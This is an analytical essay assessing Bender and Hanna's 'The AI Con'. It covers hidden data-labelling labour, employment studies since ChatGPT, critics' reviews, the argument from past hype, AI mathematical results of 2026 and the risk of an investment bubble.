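One of their cases is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. Researchers used it to train programs to recognise objects, including the neural network that made Hinton's tiny company worth bidding for in 2012. ImageNet's creators explained in their slides why they needed a crowd. They planned to check 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories, with two to five people verifying each image. With three people per image, each checking two images a second, that comes to 600 million seconds of work,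 or about 19 years for one person working without a break.

They turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for very small jobs, which let them split the labelling among thousands of strangers and pay per task. The pay could be a few cents, according to Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*. A celebrated advance in automation thus relied on a great deal of cheap human work. ZNetwork's review estimates the workforce at 67,000 people in 167 countries, while the slides give 49,000 in the same number of countries for 2007 to 2010.

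The other well-known case is in Kenya, where workers at a contractor, Sama, labelled examples of violent or sexually abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep ChatGPT from producing it. ZNetwork quotes the book as saying they earned less than two dollars a day, which is far too low. Time, which broke the story in January 2023, reported pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). The lowest-paid workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), or more than ten dollars for an eight-hour day at the bottom rate. That is still very little for reading descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide all day, so the book's argument doesn't depend on the lower figure.

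The book has a section called "AI Is Always People". A hostile blog review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that the section's evidence is human oversight of some self-driving cars, which would show at most that "AI is SOMETIMES people". The slogan is always true if it means that people wrote the training text and built the system, but people make every product. If it means that somebody is secretly doing the task while the customer waits, "sometimes" is right, since nobody is typing a chatbot's answers. Resnikoff gives two examples of such hidden work. French supermarkets boasted of AI that spotted shoplifters, while workers in Madagascar watched the cameras for 90 to 100 euros a month. Workers in the Philippines processed more than 70 percent of the orders in an "AI-driven" system for American drive-through restaurants.

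If somebody in the Philippines takes each order, the work has moved, and every further order needs more of it. But the Kenyan workers labelled data for a filter that OpenAI could run on any number of conversations without paying them again. Even with hidden labour of that kind, the total amount of work for people could fall substantially.

### Useless, and a threat to jobs

The same blog review finds a contradiction in the book: "If AI produces useless slop, then how is it replacing writers?" Bender and Hanna answer that a machine doesn't have to do a job well for a manager to prefer it. They say that companies lay off designers and journalists, then rehire them at a fraction of their old pay to fix the software's output.

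The cut-up stocking shows that this can happen. It was worse than the stocking it competed with, but it was cheap and people bought it. Merchant, who has collected stories from hundreds of workers, hears something similar from illustrators. They say they have lost most work on pictures for internal presentations and company magazines, where clients will accept an image that is 60 or 70 percent as good.

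This answer avoids a contradiction, but it concedes that the technology has some use. Companies will pay for it because it does part of a job cheaply, and the more such jobs there are, the harder it is to dismiss the technology as a con. Merchant, a critic of the industry, accepts that AI can write decent routine code and says there is little debate about it.

Managers may also be blaming AI for cuts they wanted anyway. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that AI is "a very useful excuse" for layoffs, though she thinks some managers have come to believe in it.

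Evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a publisher replaces half its translators. If it has accepted worse translations to save money, readers who compare old and new translations without knowing which is which will prefer the old ones, complaints will rise, and the remaining staff will spend much of their time on corrections. If the software does the work, quality will hold up while total hours fall, including those of freelancers and contractors abroad. If AI is just an excuse for the cuts, publishers that hardly use it will be cutting as many translators as those that use it heavily.

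Resnikoff cites a study in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant handled 14.2 percent more calls, but argues that such systems get their results by making people work faster or by deskilling the work. The study also found that customers became more polite and fewer workers quit, which one wouldn't expect if the assistant were simply pushing people to work harder.

### Employment since ChatGPT

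Hanna's evidence for the slogan is a Danish survey of 25,000 workers. She told Hendrix that it found no real increase in productivity, or at least that the tools had created more new tasks than gains. The survey comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers did not.

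Chatbots saved users 3 percent of their time on average and created new tasks, so Hanna's summary is only a little harsh. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. That supports the slogan's claim that AI won't take your job, but not its other half, at least on pay. Denmark's strong unions may make it a poor place to look for wage cuts, though, and we can't tell from pay records whether work has become faster, duller or more closely watched.

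The workers in those surveys used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's. A follow-up, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), still found no change in pay two years after the tools arrived. But it found people changing occupations in a way that fits the hopeful view that AI may help workers move into better-paid jobs.

American data look worse for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and by how exposed each occupation is to AI. They found no general loss of jobs, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers. In an earlier version, they found that older workers in the same occupations had gained jobs, and that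 the losses came where AI automates tasks rather than helps people do them. Wages had hardly changed, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025).

If AI caused that gap, it left fewer jobs for beginners but about the same pay for those who have one, which is nearly the reverse of what Hanna predicted. The cause is uncertain because exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers did with it. Companies that hired too many programmers in 2021 would have taken on fewer graduates later even without AI.

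Other American studies found evidence against the prediction that jobs would get worse. *The (Short-Term) Effects* found higher earnings in more exposed occupations and little or no change in unemployment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), growing exposure was associated with a smaller share of part-time workers, about 12 more minutes of work a week and roughly 2 percent higher hourly pay, though the pay estimate was the least reliable of the three.

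## How critics answer the argument from past hype

Most reviewers of *The AI Con* accepted what Bender and Hanna say about the AI industry. Their disagreements with the book were usually about the technology and how much we can infer from a long history of exaggeration about what it does now.

### The reviews

The science writer James Gleick accepts almost all of the book's argument. In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* (2025), an essay for the New York Review of Books, he agrees that language models neither think nor understand, and he makes the argument from precedent himself. He quotes Marvin Minsky telling Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, was three to eight years away. Gleick remarks that we hear less about greasing cars now, but that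 otherwise "the predictions have the same flavor". His modern examples include Elon Musk, who expected AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought a system that could "prove unsolved mathematical theorems" might arrive in 2026.

The Guardian and Science also reviewed the book favourably, at least in the lines its website reprints under *Reviews*. The Guardian's reviewer was persuaded that relying on AI is bad for everyone, and Science's reviewer said the book shows how exaggerated promises and apocalyptic fears sustain the con. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, but the one from New Scientist still contains a reservation. Its reviewer called many of Bender and Hanna's arguments about harm compelling and correct, whether or not the systems "might be more powerful than they suggest". That seems right, since a wrongful arrest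 is just as wrong however capable chatbots turn out to be.

Campbell Wilson, who runs a laboratory that develops AI for law enforcement, makes a similar argument in *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?* (2025). He agrees that "AI" is a marketing term and that the forecasts of mass job losses are hype, but says the technical progress is undeniably remarkable. He also tells an old joke about someone who extrapolated from the growth in Elvis impersonators and concluded that by 2043 everyone on Earth would be one. He aims the joke at AI futurists, but it applies equally to people who extrapolate from past failures.

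Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, thinks Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the technology leads them to underrate its dangers. In The India Forum's *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), he praises their attack on the algorithms that advise American judges on bail. But he finds it inexplicable that their discussion of AI in science leaves out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went partly to researchers who had used AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Raju mainly worries that the United States will use AI to regain its dominance over countries like India, which it could hardly do if the technology were worthless.

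In LLRX's *Book Review*, Jerry Lawson, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, acknowledges several real problems, including data centres' energy use and developers' habit of changing the criteria for success when they devise benchmarks. But he finds the book relentlessly negative, and complains that Bender and Hanna lump older systems, such as credit scoring and facial recognition, together with generative AI. He says the difficulty of building self-driving cars isn't particularly relevant to chatbots. That is a fair point about the technology, but it does less to weaken the argument about promoters, since a company can exaggerate about any product.

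Lawson also faults Bender and Hanna for claiming more from history than it supports. They quote Ethan Mollick, a business professor they don't name, as saying that AI could be the "biggest equity opportunity" education has ever had. They answer that "we know from a long history of ed tech" that it won't be. Lawson, who once taught in a crowded middle school in one of the poorest counties in West Virginia, replies that he doesn't know this at all.

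The most hostile review is *"The AI Con" Con*, on the blog Bentham's Bulldog. Its author says that Bender and Hanna's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but is now out of date. He also objects to their habit of tracing ideas to disreputable origins, such as linking intelligence testing and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) to eugenics. He says their book would be no worse if a eugenicist had invented the word "con". He is right that a term's origin has no bearing on whether a product works, but the argument from precedent relies on sellers' past falsehoods, which do bear on how far to trust what they say next.

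Luke Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland, accepts that AI is a con but draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. In a review that Scroll.in republished from The Conversation, he argues that fossil fuels, private cars and factory automation did comparable harm, which "hardly dented their uptake". He thinks that disputing AI's intelligence is a losing strategy, because managers want the technology to work and a simulation of thinking is often enough for them. If Munn is right, history gives little reason to expect AI to fade away because it is harmful and oversold.

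### Premises and conclusion

In steps, the argument from precedent runs roughly like this:

1. Since the 1950s, promoters of AI have repeatedly claimed more than their systems could do.
2. Today's promoters have the same motives, with more money at stake.
3. They would therefore probably make their present claims whether or not the claims were true.
4. So the fact that they make a claim is little or no evidence for it.

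Bender and Hanna sometimes write as if there were a fifth step, that the claims are false, but this doesn't follow.

If a promoter makes claims regardless of whether they are true, hearing a claim makes it neither more nor less likely to be true. Suppose there are a hundred things a promoter could claim about AI, of which twenty are true, and the promoter makes each claim with probability 0.95. On average we will hear 19 true claims and 76 false ones, so 20 percent of the claims we hear will be true, the same share as in the original hundred. Hearing a claim would make it less likely to be true only if promoters preferred false claims to true ones. If they made 95 percent of the false claims but only half of the true ones, we would hear 10 true and 76 false on average, and the chance that any one of them was true would fall to about 12 percent. But it is hard to see why a company would usually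 keep quiet about the products that work.

Now suppose somebody tests all 95 claims, and the test passes 90 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones. On average, about 17 true claims and fewer than one false claim pass. The promoter is no more honest than before, but a claim that passes is about 96 percent likely to be true.

We could get the starting figure of 20 percent from history by counting how often similar claims had come true. That is a legitimate use of precedent, and it may justify a very low starting figure, but we can't then lower the figure again for the same history each time a promoter makes a claim. We also have to decide which claims are similar. Aaron Hughey, who reviewed the book warmly in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*, observes that every innovation has had people preaching that "this will change everything", a group that includes the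 people who were right about the private car.

Gleick's own examples show that one can learn little about a forecast's accuracy from how it sounds. Minsky's deadline passed in 1978 without the machine he had predicted, and Musk's passed at the end of 2025. Amodei's forecast about unsolved theorems sounded much the same but came true on time.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an OpenAI proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed in September, and hundreds of solutions to other open questions followed in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that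 he and Claude had found.

Anyone with a computer can check the 17.4 million lines of Lean in that proof, so nobody has to trust Anthropic about it. The company also could not have searched for a famous problem that happened to be easy for machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

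The result refutes some of what Bender and Hanna say about science. In a passage quoted on Bentham's Bulldog, they write that with systems trained on past data "the visible possibilities are narrow indeed". Bender similarly told TIME that anyone who expects a machine-learning system to learn things outside its training data is "expecting magic". This is true in one sense, because a proof is built from axioms and earlier theorems that people had already written down. But a system trained on existing mathematics produced a proof that nobody had written down and that had eluded people since 1859, so the possibilities were not so narrow. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about laboratory sciences, which have no equivalent of Lean.

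It also damages their favourite explanation of why chatbots seem clever, which is that readers imagine a mind behind the text. In her encyclopedia article, Bender suggests that "reasoning" in a language model may be a mismatch between what the system does (output likely next words) and how its testers interpret it. This explains ELIZA well, but it can't account for the Riemann proof, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible it looks.

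Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge did guide the work, but he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Human guidance also doesn't explain every result from that autumn. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

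Some people refused to believe the Riemann proof. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a supposed debunking and the many people who spread it. Perhaps they had learned to distrust AI companies, which is sensible, and then extended that distrust to a proof they could have checked by computer.

Whether Claude understands the mathematics is a separate question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using the name that Bender and her co-authors gave to language models, and then had to explain to indignant readers that he was being ironic. The irony depends on the assumption that a parrot couldn't do such a thing. Someone who thinks understanding requires having experiences, or intending to tell us something, can accept the proof and still deny that Claude understands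 it.

Raju offers a better argument, based on the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from Othello games and had it predict the next move. The model never saw a board. It learned to play legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise, and when the researchers examined its internal workings they found a representation of the game. Raju infers that language models must also build some representation of the world to answer long questions sensibly. Bender could reply that the moves fully determine an Othello board, whereas what people have written about cats doesn't fully describe a cat. That is true, but she would be conceding that a model can, at least sometimes, learn about the thing its data describe and not just the form of the data.

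Critics also object that human brains may be prediction machines too. As Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put it, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender answers in the encyclopedia with another argument from precedent. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano, and twentieth-century writers compared it to telephone wiring. She concludes that the computer is only the latest metaphor and that we don't have to accept it. This history is a reason for caution, but the failure of the piano theory is not evidence against the computer theory, which has to be judged by what neuroscientists find.

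The question of who benefits is just as open, and the proof may have made it more urgent. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complains that AI companies now control machines that bring scientific power, and cites the proof in calling for democratic oversight. The group also says that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, a doubt that the Lean community settled almost at once. The complaint about power doesn't depend on that doubt, and is more troubling if the machines work.

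De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof should give people insight, which this one so far hasn't. Mathematicians had a similar quarrel in 1976, when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem, so the demand for insight wasn't invented just to keep machines out. Still, we now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can rely on it in further work even if nobody finds the proof illuminating.

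### Who forecast well

A review of 18 months of AI forecasts suggests that mathematics was not just a lucky exception to a record of overpromising. Benjamin Todd, a writer more bullish on AI than most, published the review as *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

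Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as Bender and Hanna would predict. But a reader who had believed the leaders would have been closer to the truth than one who had split the difference with the sceptics, which is awkward for Bender and Hanna. In terms of the arithmetic above, the leaders' forecasts carried some information. The recent record doesn't support assuming the opposite of what promoters say, although eighteen months of unusually fast progress don't cancel seventy years of missed deadlines, and benchmark scores aren't the same as usefulness.

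### Will the bubble burst?

Bender and Hanna predict that "this bubble will burst, with luck sooner rather than later". The prediction has no date, so it can't be proved wrong, a fault they would notice in a promoter's forecast. It also combines two events, either of which could happen without the other. Investors might lose a great deal of money, or the technology might turn out not to do much.

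Suppose a company borrows $50 billion to build data centres and owes $5 billion a year in interest. Its customers pay $4 billion a year more than the centres cost to run. The company goes bankrupt, even though its customers think the service is well worth the price. Somebody then buys the data centres for $20 billion and makes a good profit from them.

The first event is a real possibility. Wendy Grossman's review of *The AI Con* (2025) describes Nvidia putting $100 billion of chips into a data centre for OpenAI, while Oracle borrows $100 billion to supply OpenAI with computing. A year later the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank thought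 some share prices still looked stretched despite recent falls and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

Those falls came during AI's best year yet in mathematics. Marcus asked in his subtitle why the Riemann proof wasn't "immediately rescuing the market". Proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't bring in money to pay interest on bonds, and a fall in Oracle's share price wouldn't make the theorem false.

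Revenue is better evidence than share prices of whether customers find the products useful, and it has grown faster than sceptics expected. Grossman cited a projection of $85 billion for 2029 as a sign that the spending would never pay off. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is only a sixth of the $600 billion that Hanna said the industry needs, and revenue isn't profit. Bender and Hanna may yet be right that investors will lose heavily, but if so, it will be because the investors paid too much for something that many people were buying.

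### What Bender and Hanna say now

Bender complains that promoters rely on "citations to the future", meaning that they support today's claims with results nobody has yet obtained. This was a good answer to Amodei in 2025, when a machine that proved famous theorems was only a forecast. A machine has since done this, but Bender's complaint still applies to predictions that haven't come true, such as Amodei's that AI will double the human lifespan.

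In her encyclopedia article, which she finished in January 2026 and Oxford published in June, she concludes that no technology sold as AI lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" made for it. She also argues that translation, chess, protein folding and conversation need separate systems. That fairly described most AI for decades, but it doesn't fit Claude, which holds conversations, translates, writes computer code and proves theorems.

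Another of Bender and Hanna's replies would hold however much chatbots improved. Lawson describes an interview in which the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short holiday in Paris. They advised him to look at French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips. Lawson found this condescending, since Kantrowitz doesn't speak French. But they were saying that talking to strangers is part of the point of a holiday.

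Bender and Hanna have not softened. In August 2026 Bender announced a newsletter on how to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. The next month, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), she and Hanna criticized Altman's announcement that we are already in "the Singularity", along with essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg on superhuman AI. They looked for the motives behind the manifestos, much as they do in the book. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), from 16 November, four days before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, they discussed how American voters had just rejected AI boosters and new data centres while leading Democrats courted the industry anyway.
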